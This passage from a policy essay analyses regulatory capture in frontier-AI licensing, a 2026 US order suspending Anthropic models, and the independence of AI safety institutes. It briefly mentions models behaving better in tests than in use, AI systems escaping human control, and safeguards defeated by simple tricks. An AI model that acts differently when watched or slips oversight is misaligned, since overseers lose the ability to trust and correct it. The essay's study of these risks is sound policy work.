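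### Who pays, who waits and whom officials know

A licence would require developers to pay for compliance measures such as tests, reports and security staff. Anthropic's proposed size thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but not a new laboratory that spent more than $1 billion a year on research before it had anything to sell.

Delay is a separate cost, and it can hurt a start-up more than a large developer. Suppose a review takes three months and a large developer earns $5 billion a month from its existing models. If the new model would add 5 percent to that revenue, the developer forgoes $750 million, or about 1.25 percent of a year's revenue. A start-up with $300 million in the bank and no product might spend $50 million a month on staff and computers, so the same wait would use up half its money.

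A review that covers only the most capable models would instead burden the leading developer. If rivals need six months to match a new model and keep working during the review, a one-month review shortens the leader's advantage by a sixth. The leader would lose more if its own staff could not use the model during the review, because developers use their newest models to build the next ones.

A company also benefits from being known to the regulator, even when its costs are the same as its competitors'. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, officials need less new evidence about a company they have dealt with before. An established AI developer would also know which tests officials trusted. Start-ups can gain some of this familiarity through their founders and staff. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving with three senior colleagues to found Discovery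 Loop, and most AI regulators would already know of him.

| | Compliance | Delay | Being known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large developers that keep their weights private** | Small beside their revenue | Shortens their lead, but older models still earn money | An advantage, unless the government dislikes them |
| **New developers** | Nothing if exempt, heavy if not | Could exhaust their money | A disadvantage, unless the founders are famous |
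| **Open-weight developers** | Heavy if they must answer for changes other people make | Much as for other firms of their size | Depends on whether officials trust open release |
| **Foreign rivals** | Little, unless they sell in the licensing country | They gain while licensed rivals wait | Suspicion is likelier than trust |

An American licensing requirement could stop American cloud companies from hosting an unapproved Chinese model, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights. Large American developers would therefore have a strong argument for either looser rules for themselves or stricter rules for open models. The theory that incumbents use regulation to keep out competitors predicts that they would seek stricter rules for open models. That theory would look doubtful if they lobbied to keep open models exempt.

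### Can officials see what they are licensing?

Carpenter and Ezell asked whether frontier AI meets the conditions that make drug approval workable. They concluded that it often did not, but stressed that this could change.

A drug regulator knows what it has approved, because the molecule stays the same. But a customer can fine-tune an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either may change what the model can do. If an AI regulator ignores such changes, a dangerous version can spread without review. If it tries to review them all, it will have far more applications than it can handle, so it will have to decide which changes matter. Companies with good lawyers should do well in disputes over those decisions.

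The regulator must also be able to measure the danger. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how often it occurs. AI testers mostly look for harms they have already imagined, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. Carpenter and Ezell compared AI testing to bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Officials who cannot measure a model's risk may judge the company's reputation instead, which would favour established developers even if nobody lobbied.

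Somebody must then check that the companies ran the tests. Even the FDA has trouble with this once a drug is on sale. Companies whose drugs it approved in 2008 promised 85 further studies and had completed 26 of them five years later. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI has no similar workforce.

Finally, the regulator has to detect developers who never apply for a licence. Health insurers help the FDA with this problem, because they seldom pay for unapproved drugs. Carpenter and Ezell thought that companies renting out computing power might similarly notice a huge training run. That check has become less reliable as developers have learned to train strong models with less compute.

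They also suggested that approval regulation may work only when a few companies dominate an industry, because officials can then watch them all. That would give an AI regulator its own reason to tolerate a shrinking number of developers, even if the industry had not captured it.

### Would a government use the power for safety?

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that capture is a serious and possibly likely problem for many kinds of AI safety rule, because companies can use regulation to harm customers and competitors. He argued that any ethical assessment of such a rule should account for this risk. Carpenter and Moss's distinction between weak and strong capture is a good reason not to treat his argument as a case against all regulation, since a licence that raised prices could still be worth having if it also prevented a catastrophe.

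Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, went further in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), arguing that governments have little reason to care about harms that are global and far in the future, and strong reasons to speed up AI for their own purposes. He expected rules against misuse to tend to protect well-organised groups, and governments to do little about AI systems that escape human control. The Atomic Energy Commission gives his view some support, because it built weapons and promoted the reactors it was supposed to regulate.

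The American review system that began in 2026 also supports it. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to measure models' cyber abilities, which already matter to spies and soldiers. It does not direct them to measure the risk of losing control of a model, which is one of Amodei's four dangers.

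One reply to Tabarrok is that developers also have short horizons, so a government with poor incentives might still do better than companies racing one another. His argument also assumes that a country without an AI licensing law can keep its government out of AI, but US officials took a model off the market in June 2026, when the country had no such law.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. The requirement also covered foreigners working for Anthropic in the United States. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reported that the company had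 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

An American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that the letter cited the danger of military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia using the models. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check.

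According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and the other lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence when foreign military intelligence might obtain its product. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip makers, but it had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software over the internet was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

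OpenAI's turn came less than two weeks later:

- By 25 June, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch, and reported that Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick the day before.
- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group. The same day, Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5.
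- On 30 June Commerce ended its order against Anthropic, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).
- On 9 July OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, after tests by CAISI and meetings with officials.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its limited release as voluntary. But the government had just forced a rival's models off the market, so it is doubtful that OpenAI was free to refuse.

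### A rulebook that few companies have read

Executive Order 14409 was supposed to make such reviews more orderly. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order gives companies no right to sue under it, so a developer that thinks officials have treated a rival better must sue under another law.

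Industry seems to have influenced the length of the review. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, noted that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The final length was 30 days, the kind of compromise Peltzman's model predicts, in which the industry gets part of what it wants.

Officials wrote the detailed framework by 1 August and briefed companies on it three days later. Axios's *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people at the briefings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Various officials run the review instead of a single agency, so it is hard to know whom to blame for a bad decision.

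OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the briefing, but most smaller developers did not. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported fears that excluded companies would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. In a September letter led by ARI (2026) and another non-profit, 28 groups from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework, warning that secrecy could enable capture and entrench the largest laboratories. Stan (2026) made the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The exclusion was not complete, since Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open models, had attended a briefing on the planned order in May, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026).

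Exempting open models may help their developers by sparing them the delay, or hurt them if customers come to prefer government-reviewed models. The exemption also suits Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Lutnick and the president the week before the briefing. That timing is weak evidence that he influenced the framework, because officials had other good reasons to exempt models they could not recall once released.

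The government has kept most of the framework secret. Officials released 132 pages of records in September after the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued. Marcus (2026) said in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records disclosed very little. The White House cyber office later refused to hand over key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

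### Favour, extraction or emergency?

Entry-barrier capture poorly explains what happened in June, because the government targeted two of the leading developers. It would be more plausible if the company that raised the alarm about Anthropic turned out to be a competitor. The August framework fits the theory somewhat better, since the largest companies learned the rules first, but it also places the burden of review on them and not on their open-weight rivals.

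The June order came quickly and was short-lived, which is consistent with an emergency response. So is the treatment of OpenAI, since a source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's. But an emergency does not explain why the order covered every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Officials might have panicked and drafted the order too broadly, or they might have wanted a total shutdown without ordering one.

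Political favour is the main rival explanation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was targeting the company. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI a request. But OpenAI had been showing its model to officials since before the order and had not yet released it, so a request was enough. The restrictions also lasted similar periods, 18 days for Anthropic and about 13 for OpenAI. If the government published its tests of both models, outsiders could see whether it had treated equal risks equally.

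There is little sign of what McChesney calls rent extraction, where politicians drop a threat in return for support. Officials did gain early access to the models and a say in who else could use them. These powers are useful for national security, but officials can also use them to grant favours. Rent extraction would be a better explanation if later releases went faster for companies that had donated money or struck deals with the White House, as Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk did before receiving their FDA vouchers.

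The evidence so far suggests a real security scare that officials handled with powers loose enough to hide favouritism if there was any.

### Would a licensing law leave less to discretion?

A licensing law could require published standards, written reasons and equal treatment. A rejected developer could then compare its case with others, and a court could check the decision against the published standards. Anthropic asked for this kind of process while objecting to the June order, and repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

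Classified tests would weaken these protections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the current standard and decides who meets it, and that there are no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It proposed giving the assessments to research centres that already do classified work for the government and take no money from developers. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put a civilian body in charge. Either change would make favouritism harder to hide, though a president who can dismiss the civilian body's head could still pressure it.

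Under a licence, officials can punish a developer just by delaying, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with World Airways. Letting the developer go ahead after a deadline would prevent this, but officials who want weak regulation could then get it just as quietly by letting the deadline pass. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan for compulsory CAISI tests that could not block a model and that developers could ignore once a deadline passed. Such a rule works only if CAISI has enough staff to finish the tests in time, so a government could weaken it by cutting CAISI's budget.

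Courts would also have to be much faster than usual. Suppose that an unlawful ban costs a developer $200 million a month. If a court takes six months to lift it, the developer loses $1.2 billion even though it wins, so it would make large concessions to avoid the ban. If the court rules in two weeks, the loss is about $100 million and the threat of a ban is much weaker. The order against Anthropic ended after 18 days, before most courts would have ruled on it. Fast-tracked lawsuits, and temporary orders that lapse unless a court upholds them, are therefore among the most valuable parts of Anthropic's proposal.

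Even a well-written licensing law would leave the Commerce Department's export powers in place unless Congress limited them. An administration that disliked a licensing decision could then send another letter like the one of 12 June. A licence would reduce the government's discretion over releases only if the law also said when officials could bypass it. Otherwise, developers would need to satisfy the licensing agency and stay on good terms with the Commerce Secretary, which is easier for large companies with offices in Washington.

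## Can AI safety institutes stay independent of labs and governments?

Deciding whether a model is safe to release requires testing it, which AI safety institutes do in the United States and Britain. These institutes depend on developers for access to new models and on governments for their continued existence, so either group could make an institute less willing to report what it finds.

### Testing by invitation

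A developer that dislikes an institute's report can refuse to let it test the next model. Suppose that an institute tests four of a developer's models a year, and that each test does one unit of good because the developer quietly fixes the faults. Publishing a damning report would do three more units of good by warning customers. If the developer then shut the institute out for three years, the public would lose 12 tests, worth 12 units of good. The institute should therefore stay silent if it thinks the chance of being shut out is above one in four.

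Public choice theory predicts that if a safety institute depends on a lab's goodwill for access to models, it will deliver bad news privately or publish it without naming the company, even when its staff have the best of motives. If a law guaranteed access, the same people would no longer have this reason to hold back.

Public choice theory makes no firm prediction about how testers who hope to work for a developer will behave, since the patent examiners and SEC lawyers responded to similar hopes in opposite ways. Its theorists also disagree about whether the head of an institute would seek a much larger budget, which Niskanen would expect and Dunleavy would not.

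The American and British institutes also have no statute of their own, so a minister can rename one, replace its head or stop its reports without a vote. Control by developers should show up as lost access to models and softened reports, and control by politicians as dismissals and direct orders.

### How CAISI became CAISSI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also shifted its focus towards national security risks and foreign models, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A NIST staff presentation (2025) described the new centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research.

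In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the centre test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, bringing the number of developers to five. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the two older agreements had been renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. The centre could test the companies' models before and after release, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

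Developers may have more to lose by refusing than the example above assumes. Nick Patience, an analyst quoted by CIO Dive, called the new agreements "a form of political insurance" for the developers' business customers, who don't want a supplier out of favour in Washington. That protection is limited, since the Defense Department declared Anthropic a security risk even though the company had an agreement with the centre.

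The centre's second name change came from a White House order on terminology and had nothing to do with testing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that it covers websites, letters and other documents that are not statutes. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), shows an edit on 30 September. By 12 October, news reports were calling the centre CAISSI, with the last two letters standing for "Super Intelligence".

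The order defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence, so the new name gave the centre no new tasks. The renaming does show how little protects the centre. Congress has never set its name or duties in law, so the president was free to rename it as part of a change of vocabulary.

### Orders from above

The White House interfered with the centre repeatedly during 2026:

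- In April it removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Lutnick also invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre.
- In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.
- In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of leading models.
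- In July Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Quartz (2026) noted that the Commerce Department gave no reason.
- In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

The account of the first three events comes mainly from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety groups. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports the October plan, citing a White House official who spoke to The Information. The official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. That may be partly right, and some observers thought the centre would gain influence and money by being closer to the president. But the move would also make it easier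 for the president's staff to learn of an awkward result before anyone else and decide what happened to it.

Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. A government could reasonably worry about a tester who had just left a company he would be testing, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, stayed on as the centre's head of AI safety. This suggests that having worked at a developer can be a liability as well as a source of influence, depending on which developer the government favours.

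The centre had little influence over the most important decisions. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department forced it off the market in June, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among people with access to the president, including the Treasury secretary, the chief of staff, the former adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

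This makes it harder to judge how much influence the industry has. There is no public evidence that developers softened the centre's reports or asked for the publishing halt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) noted that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But companies have little reason to capture an office that makes no decisions. If they can reach the president's advisers directly, they can get what they want even if the testers stay honest.

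The evidence that the White House controlled the centre is therefore much stronger than the evidence that developers did, and this control took exactly the form we would expect given the lack of a statute. The case for control by developers would be stronger if drafts of the centre's reports showed that it had removed findings at a company's request, or if officials had blocked reports about politically friendly companies and released reports about others.

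### Assessments of other countries' models

The publishing halt was not complete. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. But the centre's own web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (NIST), lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the first news of the halt. The centre had also published critical evaluations of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, in September 2025 and May 2026.

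The US institute once published results on American models too. In late 2024, before it was first renamed, it and the British institute released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

There are innocent reasons for Chinese models to dominate the later reports. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so the centre needs no company's permission to test it and reveals few secrets by describing it. A report on an unreleased American model might show foreign hackers what to steal. But the centre's official task is to lead unclassified evaluations, which weakens the argument that all its findings on American models are too sensitive to publish.

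Selective publication can mislead even if every test is fair. If testers find serious faults in three of ten American models and three of ten Chinese ones, but publish only the Chinese results, readers will learn only about the faulty Chinese models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator who asked the White House to let the centre publish again, praised its DeepSeek reports for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. The reports probably were useful, but customers also need to know how the alternatives performed.

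The centre's official duties give it a reason to prefer this pattern. Besides testing models, it has to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards. If it reported that an American model could help someone build a weapon, a European official could use the report as strong evidence for stricter rules that the centre is supposed to oppose. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict when it both promoted reactors and judged their safety.

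Promotion and testing can also support each other. Foreign buyers might pay more for a model that a respected testing laboratory has checked, just as patients trust a drug more because the FDA approved it. That benefit depends on buyers believing that the laboratory would have published a bad result, and they will not believe this of an office that publishes only the faults in rivals' models.

The centre's partnerships raise a smaller question about independence. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre, made up of 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models, which usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. The result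 was useful and unflattering to the industry. But Meta, which trains frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, after the partnership had begun. Meta's shares carry no votes, and Scale says the government chose the subject. Even so, a public tester that lacks the staff to write its own tests may end up buying them from a company with a financial interest in the results.

### Britain's richer institute

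The UK AI Security Institute also began in 2023 and also tests models by agreement. It has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. Both the system card for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 credit it with finding several vulnerabilities. Neither credits CAISI with any. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.)

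The credits show that testing by invitation can find real faults. They are a poor measure of independence, since developers write the cards and may be happy to mention faults they have already fixed. They also do not prove that CAISI found nothing, because its results could have reached the companies or the government by other routes.

UK AISI's early publications fit the prediction about naming companies. In May 2024 it reported that simple tricks could defeat the safeguards of every model it had tested, but it identified the models only by colours, so customers could not tell whose safeguards were weakest. The joint reports later that year named the models, and developers kept cooperating, so the institute may have overestimated the risk of losing access. But those reports covered new models from companies that had agreed to the exercise. A stronger test would be whether UK AISI would publish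 a report after a developer had asked it not to.

Public choice theory suggests one reason why British ministers have been easier for their safety institute to work with. Apart from Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company, Britain has no leading frontier developer. A critical report therefore mostly embarrasses foreign firms, while a respected institute gives Britain influence it would otherwise lack. But the British government has signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and wants their investment, so it too has reasons to avoid offending them.

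UK AISI has no more legal independence from its government than CAISI. In February 2025, ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its concerns. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. These ties seem to have helped the institute, whose work informs other agencies' decisions, but a prime minister could also use them to suppress its findings. The lack of a statute makes interference possible, though British politicians have so far had less desire to interfere than American ones.

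The difference in size between the two institutes counts against Niskanen's theory. CAISI's $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year comes from a $10 million appropriation by Congress and about half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 for each technical employee, that would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computers. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027, but committee rules in the House of Representatives held one bill to $20 million. Budgets in both countries seem to depend more on what politicians want from an institute than on what its managers want. CAISI's small size does not prove Dunleavy's theory either, because its managers may have asked for more and been refused.

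### An office with legal powers

The European Union's AI Office does not need a developer's permission to examine its models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Refusing access is itself an offence, and fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum would be nearly $2 billion, compared with $3 million in New York.

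| | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | The AI Act |
| **Access to models** | By agreement | By agreement | By right, with fines for refusal |
| **Power to block a model** | None | None | Yes, within the EU |
| **Size** | About $15 million a year | Almost six times CAISI's funding and over three times its staff | More than 125 staff in 2025, many on other work |
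| **Main political master** | Increasingly the White House | The technology minister | The European Commission |

The theory predicts that the AI Office will depend less on developers' goodwill than the two institutes do, but it may still depend on developers for expertise. The office also has a milder version of CAISI's double role. It belongs to the Commission department that funds AI research and helps start-ups get computing power, so its staff include people who promote AI as well as lawyers and economists.

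In December 2026, the office had held its legal powers for only four months, too short a time for its use of them to reveal much about its independence. The Commission is slow even when it is determined to act. It opened a case against the social network X under a different digital law in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine, of €120 million. At that pace, an AI case opened on the first possible day would lead to a fine in August 2028. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

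American officials condemned the fine on X, and they would probably treat a large fine on an American AI company as a trade dispute. The commissioners who oversee the AI Office also care about tariffs and defence, so they could delay a case for reasons unrelated to the model. The office would look independent if it published a decision against a major American developer during trade talks. A series of long investigations that ended in private promises would suggest a lack of independence, especially if the Commission kept the test results secret.

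### Which reforms would help?

Most American proposals begin with a statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would write CAISI's present tasks into law and raise its budget to $20 million. The centre could plan several years ahead and recruit people who would not join an office that might close. A hostile administration would also find the centre harder to abolish. But after the Supreme Court's ruling in June, the president could probably still dismiss its director. And if the law only repeats the centre's present tasks, the centre would still have conflicting duties to test American models and to defend them abroad.

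More money would solve a different problem. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version. The larger figure, which is close to what Britain spends, includes about $25 million for developing tests and standards and $14 million for monitoring and running evaluations. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it matched Britain's share of government spending, but this is a weak argument for such a sum because testing a model costs about the same in both countries.

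Under IFP's method, computing would take only about $5.7 million of the $84 million, enough to run roughly 325 chips all year at $2 per chip-hour. An institute short of chips may underestimate what an AI agent can do, as UK AISI's tests suggest, or have to ask developers for free computing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computing facilities. Those facilities would reduce the centre's dependence on developers more than spending the same money on conferences and standards meetings.

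The source of CAISI's funding also affects its independence. IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation through which companies and philanthropists could pay for some of CAISI's work, such as fellowships and joint projects. Public choice theory gives a good reason to exclude frontier developers from funding this work, because CAISI would come to rely on the firms it tests, as Gujarat's pollution auditors did. Money from Congress arrives more slowly, but developers can't threaten to withdraw it.

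Some members of Congress have considered moving the centre out of the Commerce Department, whose mission is economic growth, and into the Department of Energy, War or State. Each has useful expertise, but none is neutral. The Energy Department has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, and the War Department buys and uses their models. A separate agency would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it might get less support when Congress sets budgets.

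The draft Great American AI Act would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, authorise $100 million for it and let it license the auditors of frontier developers. These changes would make the centre far more important and give companies a reason to capture it, because a lenient licensing rule could save every developer money. The absence of visible capture in 2026 would then be little guide to the centre's future.

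Guaranteed access would remove the developers' main threat, and Europe has shown how to write it into law, but it would not reduce pressure from the White House. Officials who could inspect every model and conceal the results would know each company's weaknesses and could choose when to use them. A duty to publish is therefore the more urgent reform in the United States. Budd asked for publication "to the extent possible", but a law with that wording would let officials withhold almost anything. A better law would set a deadline for an unclassified summary of each evaluation, covering both American and foreign models, and require the centre to tell Congress whenever it withheld details and on whose orders.

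Developers might stop offering their models for testing if they knew every result would become public. Their continued cooperation with Britain after the named reports of 2024 suggests that most would stay, at least while customers and officials expected them to. If several left, Congress would have a strong reason to make access compulsory as well.
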